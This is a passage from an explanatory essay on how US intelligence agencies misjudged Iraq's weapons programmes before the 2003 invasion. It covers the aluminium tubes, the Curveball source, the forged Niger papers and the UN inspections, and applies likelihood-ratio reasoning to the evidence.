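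Energy Department analysts agreed that the tolerances looked tighter than a rocket needed, but they did not fit a centrifuge well either. They were looser than those Iraq had used for its earlier centrifuges, and Iraq would have lost that precision when it machined the tube walls down. Inexperienced engineers copying a design also often specify tighter tolerances than they need. The CIA had already decided what the tubes were for when it examined the first batch, which was rough on the inside and had looser tolerances than later orders.

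After the war, the Iraq Survey Group's *Nuclear* chapter included several findings that complicated the rocket explanation. Iraq had built earlier rockets from tubes that fell short of the new standard. In the last months before the invasion, it made lower-quality tubes at home, flew rockets built from them and approved the looser design, but kept seeking the precise tubes abroad. Many Iraqi engineers preferred a larger rocket that was easier to make. The chapter also cited a report that someone had asked a supplier about 84 mm tubes, which would not fit the rocket's launcher.

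Investigators found that Iraq's demand for such precise tubes came mostly from the way its arms industry worked. In 2000 the industry's head, Abd al-Tawwab Huwaysh, set up a committee to make the rocket more accurate. He wanted quick results, so its members did not properly analyse why the rockets scattered. They tightened the specifications, partly to appear to be dealing with the problem. A production engineer then demanded tube walls twice as even as the rocket required. He feared having to pay for any tubes that failed inspection, and managers who could not pay such debts could go to prison. Other officials were too afraid of Huwaysh to suggest changes to the design. Iraq was still seeking the precise tubes when the invasion began, probably because the new drawings had not yet reached the people dealing with foreign suppliers.

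The Iraq Survey Group could not connect the 84 mm enquiry to Iraq. It also found that Iraq already had 500 tons of 120 mm aluminium shafts, from which it could have made wider tubes.

Some of these explanations come from Iraqi officials who had reason to deny a nuclear purpose, and their accounts did not always agree. But investigators found no design for an 81 mm aluminium rotor. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run Iraq's centrifuge programme before 1991, had hidden about 200 drawings of centrifuge parts from the inspectors and handed them over after the 2003 war. Obeidi told Albright that he would have used the designs he had already proved, not aluminium rotors, if Saddam had ordered a restart.

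The IAEA had worked out much of this before the invasion. Its inspectors read the minutes of the Iraqi committees and interviewed the engineer who had set the tolerances. He told them he wanted more accurate rockets that would not stick in the launcher. But in 2002 the tight tolerances were still a puzzle. Analysts could reasonably have said they could not explain the tolerances, as long as they also said that everything else about the tubes matched the rocket.

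### Magnets, balancing machines and carbon fibre

The estimate also cited other purchases, including magnets and balancing machines, to support its view of the tubes. Investigators later examined these purchases and a carbon-fibre project that could also have been used for centrifuges. The table draws on the Iraq Survey Group's findings.

| Purchase or project | Possible use in centrifuges | Conventional use | Evidence that would separate them |
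|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet production lines | Bearings that hold up the rotor | A missile and field telephones | The density and inner structure of the magnets. Iraq's specifications were too vague to tell. |
| Balancing machine | Balancing rotors | Turbines, pumps and compressors | The loads and speeds it could handle. Iraq's was for parts weighing hundreds of kilograms, at 3,000 revolutions a minute. UN controls covered parts of 0.9 to 23 kg at more than 5,000. |
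| Carbon-fibre winding machines | Making rotors | The Al Fat'h missile | The smallest diameter they could wind. Iraq's could go no smaller than 500 mm, and its old rotor was about 145 mm wide. |

One report connected the winding machines with an anti-tank missile 150 to 200 mm wide, much closer to the size of a rotor, but investigators could not confirm it. They found no sign that the magnets had a nuclear purpose, but they could not rule it out because looters had emptied the site.

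The estimate also wrongly said that many of the magnet plant's staff had worked on Iraq's old centrifuges. They had worked on electromagnetic enrichment, so their presence was weaker evidence of a centrifuge project than it appeared.

Several weak signs can make a strong case if they are independent. Suppose each of three purchases is 1.2 times as likely if Iraq has a nuclear programme as if it does not. Multiplying the three ratios gives about 1.7, which would raise a one-in-three estimate to 46 per cent. But these purchases probably had a common cause. From the late 1990s Iraq was earning more money under the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let it sell oil to pay for civilian imports, and its arms industry had more to spend. A country with more money to spend in this way would buy more industrial equipment of every kind. An analyst who had already allowed for the extra money should have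 raised her estimate by much less than she would by multiplying the ratios.

### Tanker trucks and satellite pictures

The evidence for chemical weapons relied heavily on satellite images of tanker trucks at depots where analysts suspected Iraq of keeping chemical shells. Crews use such trucks to put out fires as well as to wash off spilled chemical agent. Analysts inferred from the trucks that Iraq was moving chemical weapons and, as Kerr reports, went on to judge that it had increased its stockpile.

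Fire is a danger wherever people handle explosives, so tanker trucks are normal even at depots that hold only ordinary shells. Analysts therefore needed to know how often the trucks appeared at depots with no suspected chemical weapons. Someone on the ground could have found out what a particular truck was for by testing the liquid in its tank.

Analysts also thought that activity at the suspected chemical sites had increased in 2002. The WMD Commission found that the analysts had not realised the United States was photographing the sites more often. The apparent increase may have come from the extra pictures.

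Suppose a truck has visited a depot one day in ten for years. If a satellite photographs the depot 20 times in a year, the truck will appear in about two pictures. If the satellite takes 60 pictures the next year, the truck will appear in about six, and an analyst who counts only the sightings will think that activity has tripled. Dividing the sightings by the number of pictures gives about 10 per cent in both years.

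The analysts could have made this check without a secret source inside Iraq, just by asking the satellite operators how many pictures they had taken of each site, including pictures that showed nothing of interest.

### Rebuilt plants

The estimate judged that Iraq was expanding its chemical industry "primarily" to support chemical weapons. Iraq was rebuilding plants, but a country recovering from war and sanctions needs chemicals for many purposes. Chlorine, for example, is an ingredient in some chemical weapons and also makes water safe to drink. American and British officials treated a rebuilt chlorine plant at Fallujah as suspicious. UN inspectors who visited in December 2002 found that its chlorine unit was not working.

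A new roof or a repaired storage tank would look the same at a civilian plant as at a weapons plant. To show that a plant was mainly for weapons, analysts needed evidence about what happened to its products. They could have compared its output with what Iraq's waterworks and factories used, looked for purchases of the other ingredients of a nerve agent, and checked whether Iraq had equipment for the dangerous final steps of production.

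The same problem arose with biological weapons. The estimate listed a castor oil plant at Habbaniyah among the sites where Iraq could make biological agents. Castor beans yield an industrial oil, and the leftover pulp contains the poison ricin. An observer outside the plant can confirm that it is processing beans, but needs to know what the workers do with the pulp to tell whether they are making ricin.

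In October 2002, President Bush pointed to new buildings at Iraq's old nuclear sites. Inspectors visited the buildings and found no nuclear work, as ElBaradei told the Security Council the following March.

### The two hydrogen trailers

In April and May 2003, coalition forces obtained two trailers in northern Iraq fitted with tanks, pipes and pumps. By the end of May, the CIA and the DIA had announced that the trailers were mobile plants for making biological agents. The Survey Group later concluded that Iraq had almost certainly designed them only to produce hydrogen. Artillery units use hydrogen to fill weather balloons, which they send up to measure the wind before firing.

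The United States had the trailers, so specialists could take them apart, which they couldn't do with the trucks in the satellite pictures. A plant for growing bacteria needs a way to sterilise its tank and to draw off the liquid without contaminating it. A hydrogen generator needs a vessel for mixing chemicals, usually aluminium and caustic soda, and a way to collect and compress the gas. Residue in the tank can also show what its operators put in it.

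The American analysts knew about the hydrogen explanation when they announced their finding, but they preferred the biological one because they thought the trailers could make hydrogen only inefficiently. They had made a similar argument about the tubes, which they considered too good for a rocket. In both cases they assumed that Iraqi engineers would choose the most efficient design for an ordinary military job, although the CIA had expected Iraq to settle for a very inefficient centrifuge.

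They were also expecting to find mobile germ factories, because of Curveball's reports.

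## Checking human sources and documents

Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer who flew to Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison at home, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*. In a refugee centre, among many other Iraqis seeking visas, he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew germ weapons. Prados (2007) notes in *The Record on Curveball* that CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan.

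Intelligence officers who vet a human source try to find out whether he could have seen what he describes, why he is talking and whether a hostile government is directing him. Analysts can check the narrower question of whether his story is consistent and technically possible. The CIA's analysts did this with Curveball's story, but the officers responsible for his reports never vetted him.

### How his reports reached Washington

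The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001. He said that Iraq planned mobile germ factories at six sites and that in 1997 he had helped assemble one at Djerf al-Naddaf, a cluster of warehouses near Baghdad. The Germans would not let Americans question him, saying he hated Americans and spoke no English. They sent summaries to Defense HUMINT, the DIA's human intelligence branch, which passed almost 100 reports to other agencies.

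Officials at Defense HUMINT told the WMD Commission that they were only a "conduit". They thought vetting was the analysts' job and that a source was valid if analysts found his information credible. The CIA's Directorate of Operations, which ran its spies, routinely tried to vet even sources it could not meet. When one of its officers pointed out in February 2003 that nobody had vetted Curveball, a Defense HUMINT division chief wrote that he was "shocked" by the suggestion that the man might be unreliable.

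The reports also changed on their way to the Americans. Curveball spoke Arabic, some English and, later, some German. The Germans summarised the interviews in German, the DIA translated the summaries into English and summarised them again, and artists at the CIA drew the trucks. Five BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that Curveball had never claimed to have made germ weapons or seen anyone else make them, and that he had only heard rumours of a 1998 accident that supposedly killed 12 workers. The Americans believed he had been present at the accident. The CIA asked for transcripts of the interviews, which might have settled such points, but the Germans refused.

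These officials had reason to distance themselves from a disastrous case. Lord Butler blamed the BND for omitting from its reports to London the significant detail that the trucks could make only a liquid slurry unsuitable for warheads. But a prewar letter supports part of the German account. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the head of the BND wrote to George Tenet, the CIA's director, in December 2002 that experts from several services had found Curveball's information plausible but nobody had been able to verify it.

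### The warnings and the replies

The table lists the main warnings before the war, as the commission and the Los Angeles Times recount them.

| Date | Warning | How the CIA dealt with it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2000 | A doctor working for the CIA met Curveball to take a blood sample. He found him badly hungover and heard him speak excellent English. | Analysts knew the doctor was worried that Curveball might be an alcoholic, but kept using his reports. |
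| Early 2001 | The Germans said Curveball was "out of control" and that they could not find him. | Officials regarded him as difficult to manage, which did not mean he was lying. |
| 2001 | Two foreign services pointed out a wall across the route that he said the trucks took. | Analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. |
| April 2002 | Another foreign service, apparently MI6, said some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. | The same service was inclined to believe much of his reporting. Analysts pointed to its technical detail. |
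| Autumn 2002 | A German official in Washington reportedly said that Curveball might be a fabricator. | The CIA's weapons analysts defended him, and senior managers left the judgment to them. |
| January 2003 | The CIA's station in Germany called him "problematical" and urged caution about using his claims publicly. | The analysts assured the CIA's deputy director that the reporting was credible. |

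The doctor was the only American to meet Curveball before the war. He tested Curveball for antibodies that might show exposure to a germ weapon in the supposed accident, but the result was inconclusive. Curveball's good English showed that the Germans had been wrong about one of their reasons for keeping Americans away from him. It did not prove that he was lying about the trucks, but it should have made the CIA more insistent on meeting him.

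The wall was more serious because it contradicted something specific that Curveball claimed to have seen. Satellite pictures showed it in 1997, the year he said he had worked there. Even a temporary wall would have blocked the trucks while it stood. After the war, the Iraq Survey Group found block walls two metres high on three sides of the building and concluded that Iraq had built them by 1997. Analysts had discounted the evidence of the wall because it did not fit the rest of his story, which they found plausible.

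Few people could weigh all these warnings together. The CIA's weapons analysts knew about most of the early ones, but the agency did not share its internal messages about Curveball with analysts elsewhere. Senator Pat Roberts, who chaired the Senate committee, complained more broadly in *Senators Find Fault With Pre-war Iraq Intelligence* (2004) that the CIA had "sequestered" important intelligence and kept it from other agencies' analysts.

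### Why technical detail proved so little

The analysts defended Curveball mainly by arguing that his reports were detailed and technically sound. In December 2002 an aide to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, wrote a memorandum listing the reasons for believing Curveball. One was that American contractors had confirmed and replicated his design, and the aide added "(it works)".

The contractors seem to have done much less than this suggests. Leitenberg (2006), in *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity*, concluded that they had apparently only made drawings. They built no mock-up and produced no germs, not even a harmless substitute. The drawings apparently showed the equipment that the CIA and its contractor thought such trucks would need and did not closely follow Curveball's descriptions, in which case they did not test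 his story.

Even a working model would have shown only that someone could build such a truck. Curveball was a trained engineer and could have designed one without having seen one. The likelihood ratio depends on how often a truthful witness would give a workable description and how often an engineer who was making it up would. Both might do so quite often, so the ratio could be close to 1.

Analysts also confirmed that some of the buildings Curveball described existed, but he could have known the buildings without seeing what he claimed happened there. One CIA officer made this objection at a meeting in December 2002, arguing that the supposed confirmation showed only that Curveball had been to the site. When the chief analyst replied that she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, the officer said that Curveball could have found them there too.

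His defenders also took the gaps in his knowledge as a sign of honesty, just as they did his detailed knowledge. He could not name the germs the trucks were meant to produce, and he knew of the other five sites only secondhand. A BND analyst told the Los Angeles Times that it would have been easier to suspect him if he had claimed to know more.

Examining his motives for talking would have been more useful. Margaret Henoch, the CIA officer who objected at the December meeting, noticed that his information had improved while he needed help to settle in Germany and declined once he had the right to stay. That pattern is more likely with someone inventing stories for a visa than with a truthful witness, though a truthful but frightened witness might also stop talking once he was safe.

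Analysts were similarly forgiving with some informants on chemical weapons. One defector, a chemist, claimed that Iraq had made a combined nuclear, biological and chemical weapon. Analysts recognised this as absurd but still believed his claim that Iraq had learned to stabilise the nerve agent VX. Another source reported that a castor oil factory could be used to make sarin. Castor beans yield ricin, not sarin, so analysts assumed he meant the plant could make both. A source's mistakes are evidence of how much he knows, and analysts lose that evidence when they correct his mistakes.

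A third informant reported in July 2002 on Iraq's chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. Iraq kept these programmes strictly apart, so hardly anyone would have known about all four. The working analysts in each field saw only the reports on their own subject and did not notice that he claimed to know about the others. They also did not know that his information came from other people, whom nobody had identified.

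### The three sources who seemed to agree

The agencies believed three other people had confirmed that mobile germ factories existed. Each had provided one report on the subject, while Curveball had provided about a hundred.

Another asylum seeker reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable facilities for making biological weapons and was filling warheads at one near Baghdad. Satellites found no such facility there, and analysts concluded that Iraq was hiding it. The asylum seeker took back his claims in October 2003. By March 2005, Defense HUMINT had neither explained why he did so nor withdrawn his original report.

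Another source came through the Iraqi National Congress, or INC, an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted the United States to remove Saddam. The source, a former major in Iraqi intelligence, said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. The CIA and a foreign intelligence service soon judged him a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT issued a warning in May 2002. The October estimate still used his report almost five months later.

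The third source said that Iraq had fermentation units on trucks and railway cars. The commission published almost nothing else about him, so outsiders cannot judge how good a witness he was. *C.I.A. Held Back Iraqi Arms Data, U.S. Officials Say* (Risen, 2004) revealed that one of the four defectors behind the CIA's claim, a scientist, had said that his own project had nothing to do with biological weapons and that he knew of no other work on them. Risen did not say which of the four he was.

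Three independent witnesses would have greatly strengthened the case. But many exiles knew that Western governments were looking for mobile factories, and those who wanted asylum or an invasion had a reason to say the factories existed. The CIA later acknowledged a similar problem with its sources on chemical weapons. Its review found that intense interest in Iraq's weapons had made officers more willing to pass on reports from less credible people.

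Curveball's brother had reportedly worked as a bodyguard for Chalabi, but investigators who looked for signs that the INC had coached Curveball found none. The CIA concluded that INC sources had made little difference to the October estimate overall, although it thought the group had directed one source who reported on a possible new nuclear site. The DIA kept sending out reports from people linked to the group even after the estimate, including a claim that Iraq was smuggling chemical and biological weapons to Syria, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Intel Panel Releases Two Iraq Reports*.

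Several of the people involved also seem to have trusted evidence they thought someone else had. The BND officials said the Americans had repeatedly assured them that there were three or four other sources. The CIA had very little other evidence, but Tyler Drumheller, who ran its operations in Europe, at first thought the German doubts were "no big deal" because he assumed the agency had plenty.

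### Withdrawing a bad report

Defense HUMINT warned other agencies about the INC source, but it did not withdraw his report or electronically attach the warning to it, so the report stayed in circulation. An analyst who opened it later had to remember the warning and recognise that it applied to this source, although reports do not always make clear who their source is. By July 2002 analysts were using his claims again, and Colin Powell repeated them at the UN in February 2003.

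The CIA was also slow to withdraw Curveball's reports. In the summer and autumn of 2003, its analysts in Iraq found that his employer had dismissed him in 1995, the year he claimed the secret project began. His relatives said he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident, and travel records later confirmed it. By the end of October the analysts had told the head of the Iraq Survey Group that Curveball's reporting was "all false". But CIA headquarters continued to back him. One of the analysts had been among Curveball's strongest defenders before the war. According to the Los Angeles Times, the analyst's superiors accused him of "making waves" and moved him out of the weapons centre.

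In March 2004, German intelligence finally let a CIA officer question Curveball, the Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons labs. Curveball could not explain why satellite images showed a wall blocking the route he said the labs used. The CIA withdrew his reports that May, fourteen months after the invasion.

Managers had some reason to question the source before withdrawing his reports, in case he turned out to be right. But they could have attached a warning at once. Readers would still have had the reports and would have known that the agency was no longer sure of them.

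### Who in the CIA was warned

Drumheller told the commission that he had lunch with a BND representative in Washington in late September or early October 2002 and asked for access to Curveball. By his account, the German replied that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a breakdown and might be a fabricator, but that the BND would deny all this in public to avoid embarrassment. Tenet later wrote that the German, when asked about the conversation years afterwards, denied having called Curveball a fabricator and said he had warned only that nobody could verify the information. If Drumheller's account is right, the German had told him to expect such a denial.

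On 19 December Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued with one of the CIA's weapons analysts in front of McLaughlin's aide. The aide regarded the analyst as the expert on the case and played down Henoch's doubts in a memorandum the next day. Henoch said she also took her doubts to James Pavitt, head of the Directorate of Operations, and that he told her analysts should make such judgments. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed with that view.

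Drumheller also said that he told McLaughlin in late January that Curveball might be a fabricator, and that McLaughlin replied that he hoped it wasn't true. McLaughlin did not remember this conversation, and his calendar did not list it, but Henoch and Pavitt remembered Drumheller telling them about it afterwards. Drumheller said he also raised the matter with Tenet by telephone on the night before Powell's speech. Tenet agreed that they had spoken that night but denied discussing Curveball.

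The commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but less sure that he had heard the detailed reasons for them. It noticed that the criticism became milder when officers put it in writing and as it moved up the agency. Before the December meeting, for example, Henoch wrote to colleagues that Curveball had possibly been "embellishing, a bit". A busy deputy director could read that and keep using the source, but a formal notice that Curveball might be a fabricator would have been much harder to ignore.

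### The Niger papers

The agencies were no better at checking documents. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA three reports about uranium from Niger, in West Africa. One included the purported "verbatim text" of an agreement to sell Iraq 500 tons. The story fitted earlier reports that Iraq's ambassador to the Vatican planned to visit Niger in 1999.

In February 2002 the CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former American ambassador, to ask his contacts in Niger about a reported agreement to sell uranium to Iraq. A former prime minister of Niger told Wilson he knew of no uranium contract with any rogue state. He also recalled meeting an Iraqi delegation in 1999 that wanted to expand "commercial relations", which he took to mean uranium, and said he had let the matter drop. His account gave some support to both believers and sceptics, but it did not settle whether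 the agreement was genuine.

On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the American embassy in Rome papers that supposedly documented a deal for Iraq to buy African uranium. The State Department passed them to part of the CIA, which neither kept copies nor sent them to headquarters. That month INR, the State Department's intelligence bureau, told the other agencies that it doubted the papers were genuine. The CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain copies until months later, and did not immediately examine them for signs of forgery. In mid-January 2003 the analysts cited Iraq's attempts to buy African uranium in a paper for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, without mentioning INR's doubts.

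The IAEA recognized the papers as fakes as soon as it received copies from the United States. They had faulty letterheads, forged signatures, misspelled words and wrong titles for officials. One cited an out-of-date law as authority for the agreement. Another referred to a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA could have found some of these mistakes by checking a calendar and a reference book.

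The CIA then agreed that the papers were forgeries and concluded that they were also the basis of the three original reports. It recalled those reports in early April 2003, after the invasion had begun and about six months after the journalist visited the embassy. An earlier check would have mattered especially to the Energy Department. Its analysts had doubted that the tubes were for centrifuges, but they relied partly on the uranium story when they agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

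The ambassador's trip was real. Ja'far, the former head of Iraq's nuclear programme, said after the war that the ambassador had gone to invite Niger's president to Baghdad. Ja'far had reason to deny a uranium deal, but the Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq had sought foreign uranium after 1991. It did find a 2001 Iraqi embassy report about a Ugandan businessman's offer to sell uranium, which the embassy turned down, citing sanctions. The trip did little to support the papers, because a forger can easily build a false story around a real event.

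### Informants who said the programmes had ended

Before the war the CIA asked relatives of Iraqi weapons scientists to visit them and find out what they were working on. About 30 went, and all of them reported that the programmes had ended, according to James Risen's book *State of War*, which AP's *Book* (2006) summarises. One of them, Dr Alhaddad, flew home in mid-September 2002 and told CIA analysts that her brother had said there was no nuclear programme. A CIA officer later told her husband that the agency thought her brother was lying.

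The CIA did not circulate the relatives' reports, and a spokesman told Risen that they contained "nothing definitive". One such denial is weak evidence, because a frightened scientist might lie even to his sister. Suppose he would deny a real programme nine times in ten, and would always say there was no programme if there was none. The likelihood ratio is then 0.9, and one denial lowers a 70 per cent estimate only to 68 per cent. But thirty independent denials would lower it to about 9 per cent.

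The thirty scientists' reports were not independent, because the scientists all lived under the same secret police and may have had the same orders. Some may also have known nothing about a programme elsewhere. The estimate should therefore have fallen much less than if the reports had been independent. But the thirty reports were consistent and should have reached analysts, who had accepted a single report from each of the three men who seemed to confirm Curveball's story.

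The CIA also had indirect access to Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister, through a go-between who put the agency's questions to him. *Iraqi Official, Paid by C.I.A., Gave Account of Weapons* (Shane, 2006) cites former officials who said the agency had paid Sabri through French intelligence. *Saddam's foreign minister was CIA source* (Reuters, 2006) reports that the deal was made in September 2002 for more than $100,000.

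People who knew about the case later disagreed about what Sabri had said. Drumheller said on television in 2006 that Sabri had reported no active weapons programme of any kind. The Washington Examiner's *Spook Spin* contrasts this with what other former officials told the Washington Post. In their account, Sabri said that the nuclear programme was inactive, that Iraq was researching biological weapons but not making them, and that some chemical weapons existed, perhaps in the hands of loyal tribes.

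Three Republican members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then described CIA records according to which the source said that Iraq was secretly developing a nuclear weapon and was producing and stockpiling chemical ones. The senators found no document in which he denied that Iraq had such programmes. Their account has the best support because it draws on records made at the time, but those records contain what the go-between said he had heard. When CIA officers questioned the senior Iraqi official himself after the invasion, he denied having said that Iraq was making chemical weapons.

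If the records are accurate, the agencies could not have learned the whole truth from Sabri, but he did contradict Curveball on biological weapons. He reportedly said that Iraqi scientists were only "dabbling" in them, with too little success to have a real weapons programme. Weeks later, the agencies judged in their estimate that most parts of Iraq's biological weapons programme were larger and more advanced than before the Gulf War. The estimate's principal author was among the few people who had seen the report of Sabri's claims. Tenet later said that the report had "solidified and reinforced" the agencies' judgments.

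Hussein Kamil had said in 1995 that Iraq had destroyed its old weapons, and the agencies had paid little attention to that either. By late 2002 his denial was seven years old, most analysts could not see the relatives' reports, and only a few senior officials had seen Sabri's. The CIA did not circulate Sabri's reported statement that Iraq had no past or present contact with al-Qaeda and expected none. The agency later explained that the statement had not added anything new.

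## Weighing inspections that found nothing

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in late November 2002 and spent almost four months looking for the weapons described in the October estimate. Apart from missiles that exceeded the permitted range, they found no forbidden stockpile and no active programme. Many American analysts still did not lower their estimates. They expected Iraq to hide its weapons, so they took the inspectors' failure to find any as a sign that it was hiding them well.

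### Denial and deception

Intelligence agencies use the term *denial and deception* for a state's efforts to hide its activities and mislead observers. Iraq had done both in the 1990s. The agencies wrote in the October estimate that, for this reason, they were "seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts". The Senate Intelligence Committee found that Iraq was hiding some activity, but the agencies' reports did not make clear what it was hiding or why. Readers of the estimate would have concluded that Iraq's programmes were probably bigger than the agencies had described. The agencies did not add that they might be seeing so little because the programmes were dormant.

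The aluminium tubes are the clearest case. Iraq said it wanted them for rockets. The Army's National Ground Intelligence Center called this "a poorly disguised cover story" and reasoned that Iraq had invented it after realising its nuclear plans were known. The CIA also told senior officials that Iraq had a cover story, and suggested that Iraq might be exploiting press reports of the agencies' dispute about the tubes. The WMD Commission concluded that the centrifuge theory had become almost impossible to disprove, because analysts counted evidence both for and against it as support.

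Iraq would have said the tubes were for rockets if that was true, and probably also if they were for centrifuges. Its statement therefore had a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should have barely changed the analysts' estimate, but they treated it as a reason to be more confident.

Curveball said that Iraq had put its germ factories on trucks to evade inspectors, which would explain why nobody had seen one. In a memorandum for a senior policymaker, the CIA wrote that "years of fruitless searches by UNSCOM indicate they are well hidden." The searches did show that the trucks must be well hidden *if they existed*. But the CIA had assumed that they existed, and the commission saw no sign that its analysts had considered that the searches might have found nothing because there were no trucks.

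Iraq's attempts to clean up also looked like deception. Western intelligence intercepted Iraqi orders "to remove all traces of previous WMD programs" and took them for another ploy, according to *About Those Iraqi WMD*, a Middle East Forum column on a study of captured Iraqi records. The orders were genuine, but a government with an active programme might also have sent them before an inspection, so analysts had reason to find them ambiguous.

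Secret purchases were similarly weak evidence, because Iraq regularly used front companies to buy harmless goods too. Analysts argued that Iraq would not use such companies if it wanted goods for lawful purposes, but analysts who monitored the Oil-for-Food programme knew several reasons why it did. Official procedures were slow, the UN often refused goods that might have a weapons use, and secret deals made it easier for Iraqi officials to take a cut.

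### What the inspectors did

UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. The IAEA, which again handled the nuclear side, made 237 inspections at 148 sites, including 27 it had not inspected before. It told the Security Council in its *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) that its inspectors had entered more than 1,600 buildings.

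UNMOVIC's teams arrived without notice and got in promptly almost everywhere. According to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003), by the end of February the inspectors had seen no convincing evidence that Iraqi officials knew in advance where inspectors were going. They had taken more than 200 chemical and 100 biological samples, and the results so far matched Iraq's declarations. The IAEA reported that Iraq let it into every site it asked to see, including presidential compounds and private homes.

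The nuclear inspectors also looked for sites that nobody had told them about. They sampled Iraq's main rivers for radioactive traces, using tests sensitive enough to detect isotopes that Iraq was lawfully using in medicine. They drove about 8,000 kilometres with radiation detectors. They also copied some 4,000 pages and 100 gigabytes of data from trading companies and factory purchasing departments to see what Iraq had been trying to buy.

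The table sets the main suspicions beside the two agencies' findings.

| Suspicion | What inspectors examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium for a bomb | Iraq's stored uranium and the plants that had once processed it | No discrepancies in the stored uranium and no sign of revived plants |
| Centrifuges | Tubes, magnets, machine tools and records of former staff | No sign of a revival. Less than a third of the old centrifuge staff still worked at the successor company. |
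| Mobile germ factories | Declared and undeclared sites | Mobile food-testing laboratories, mobile workshops and containers of seed-processing equipment |
| Underground weapons sites | Buildings, and the ground at several places, using radar | No chemical or biological facilities |
| Chemical munitions | Military stores | A small number of empty 122 mm munitions |
| Long-range missiles | Iraq's own data, with help from outside experts | The Al Samud II exceeded the range limit, and Iraq began destroying it |

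The missiles were the inspectors' largest find, but Iraq had declared them itself, along with test flights beyond 150 kilometres. They are therefore poor evidence that the inspectors could find things Iraq was trying to hide.

The interviews were the weakest part of the inspections. UNMOVIC asked 28 people to speak without Iraqi officials present, and at first they all refused. By 7 March it had asked 38, and ten had accepted its terms, seven of them in the previous week. The IAEA interviewed 17 people at places it chose, but only two agreed to talk in private without a tape recorder. Any scientist who knew about a hidden programme would have had good reason to fear talking.

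Hans Blix, the Swedish diplomat who led UNMOVIC, interpreted his teams' results cautiously. Inspectors had long compared the amount of each weapon that Iraq said it had made with the amount it could show it had used or destroyed, and large quantities were still unaccounted for when the war began. In *Notes for the briefing of the Security Council* that June, Blix (2003) explained that the missing items might exist, but that nobody should conclude they did just because Iraq could not account for them. The lack of finds could mean, he said, that Iraq had destroyed the weapons or that it had hidden them effectively.

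The IAEA, led by Mohamed ElBaradei, drew a firmer conclusion. It reported that as of 17 March it had found "no evidence or plausible indication" of a revived nuclear weapons programme. It had not finished its investigation, and estimated that with continued Iraqi cooperation it could have given the Council credible assurance within another two to three months, though it warned that some uncertainty would have remained even then.

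### Following the tips

The agencies could test their intelligence by telling the inspectors where to look. Dawn reported that when the inspectors had visited about 125 sites, Secretary of State Colin Powell announced that the United States had begun giving them "significant intelligence". In January 2003, the Associated Press' *Inspectors have covered CIA's sites of 'concern'* counted 13 sites that inspectors had visited after American or British intelligence publicly identified them as major concerns. The inspectors had reported no sign of renewed weapons work at any of them.

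Blix later said that his teams had checked about three dozen sites where the United States and Britain believed there were weapons (The Christian Science Monitor, *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*). In June 2003 he told reporters that intelligence had led to finds in only three cases, none of them weapons of mass destruction (Los Angeles Times, 2003). An IAEA article lists the three finds as a stash of nuclear documents, some missile boosters and several empty chemical warheads. The documents were apparently the laser enrichment papers that inspectors found in a scientist's home, and they contained no evidence of work after 1991.

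If each tip had a one-in-ten chance of leading to real weapons, and the tips were independent, the chance that all three dozen would fail was about 2 per cent. The tips were probably not independent, since several may have come from the same informants, and Iraq could have moved weapons before the inspectors arrived. But the agencies had at least learned that they were bad at locating the weapons they were so sure existed. In remarks quoted by RFE/RL (2003), Blix was puzzled that there could be "100 percent certainty" about the weapons and "zero certainty" about where they were.

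The inspectors did not receive every tip. On 6 March 2003 George Tenet, the CIA's director, and Condoleezza Rice, the president's national security adviser, wrote that the inspectors had received information on all the sites of high or medium priority. The CIA acknowledged in January 2004 that it had not shared 21 of the 105 sites on its list, according to the Congressional Record (2004). An official who knew this in March 2003 had a reason to give the empty searches less weight, but also an obvious way to improve them, which was to share the remaining sites. Blix told the Council on 7 March, in UNMOVIC's oral report, that he would rather have twice as much good information about sites than twice as many inspectors.

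### Why American analysts discounted the results

The October estimate listed the Amiriyah Serum and Vaccine Institute among the places where Iraq could make biological agents. Inspectors visited it after they returned to Iraq and found no evidence of such work. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, analysts attributed this to Iraqi deception and the inspectors' inexperience. They had a point, since UNMOVIC had never worked in Iraq before. But even inexperienced inspectors had some chance of finding a weapons laboratory, so their finding nothing was still some evidence that there wasn't one.

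The CIA issued reports rejecting the IAEA's findings on the tubes. It suggested that Iraq was fooling the inspectors and repeated that the tubes were for centrifuges, but told readers little about the IAEA's evidence. Readers therefore had no good way to judge whether the inspectors or the CIA was wrong.

Deutsche Welle's *Blix Speaks of Personal Anger over Iraq* recounts Blix's later complaint that the Americans had believed defectors more than the inspectors. He had his own work to defend, but he had long suspected that Iraq was hiding weapons, most likely anthrax.

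Critics could also fairly complain about Iraq's cooperation. Resolution 1441 required Iraq to cooperate "immediately, unconditionally and actively". Blix told the Council on 7 March that Iraq had become more active since the end of January, but that steps taken three or four months after the resolution could not count as "immediate". A government could reasonably call the delay a breach of the resolution, but it was much weaker evidence of hidden weapons, because Iraq could be slow and grudging whether or not it had any.

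### An illustrative calculation

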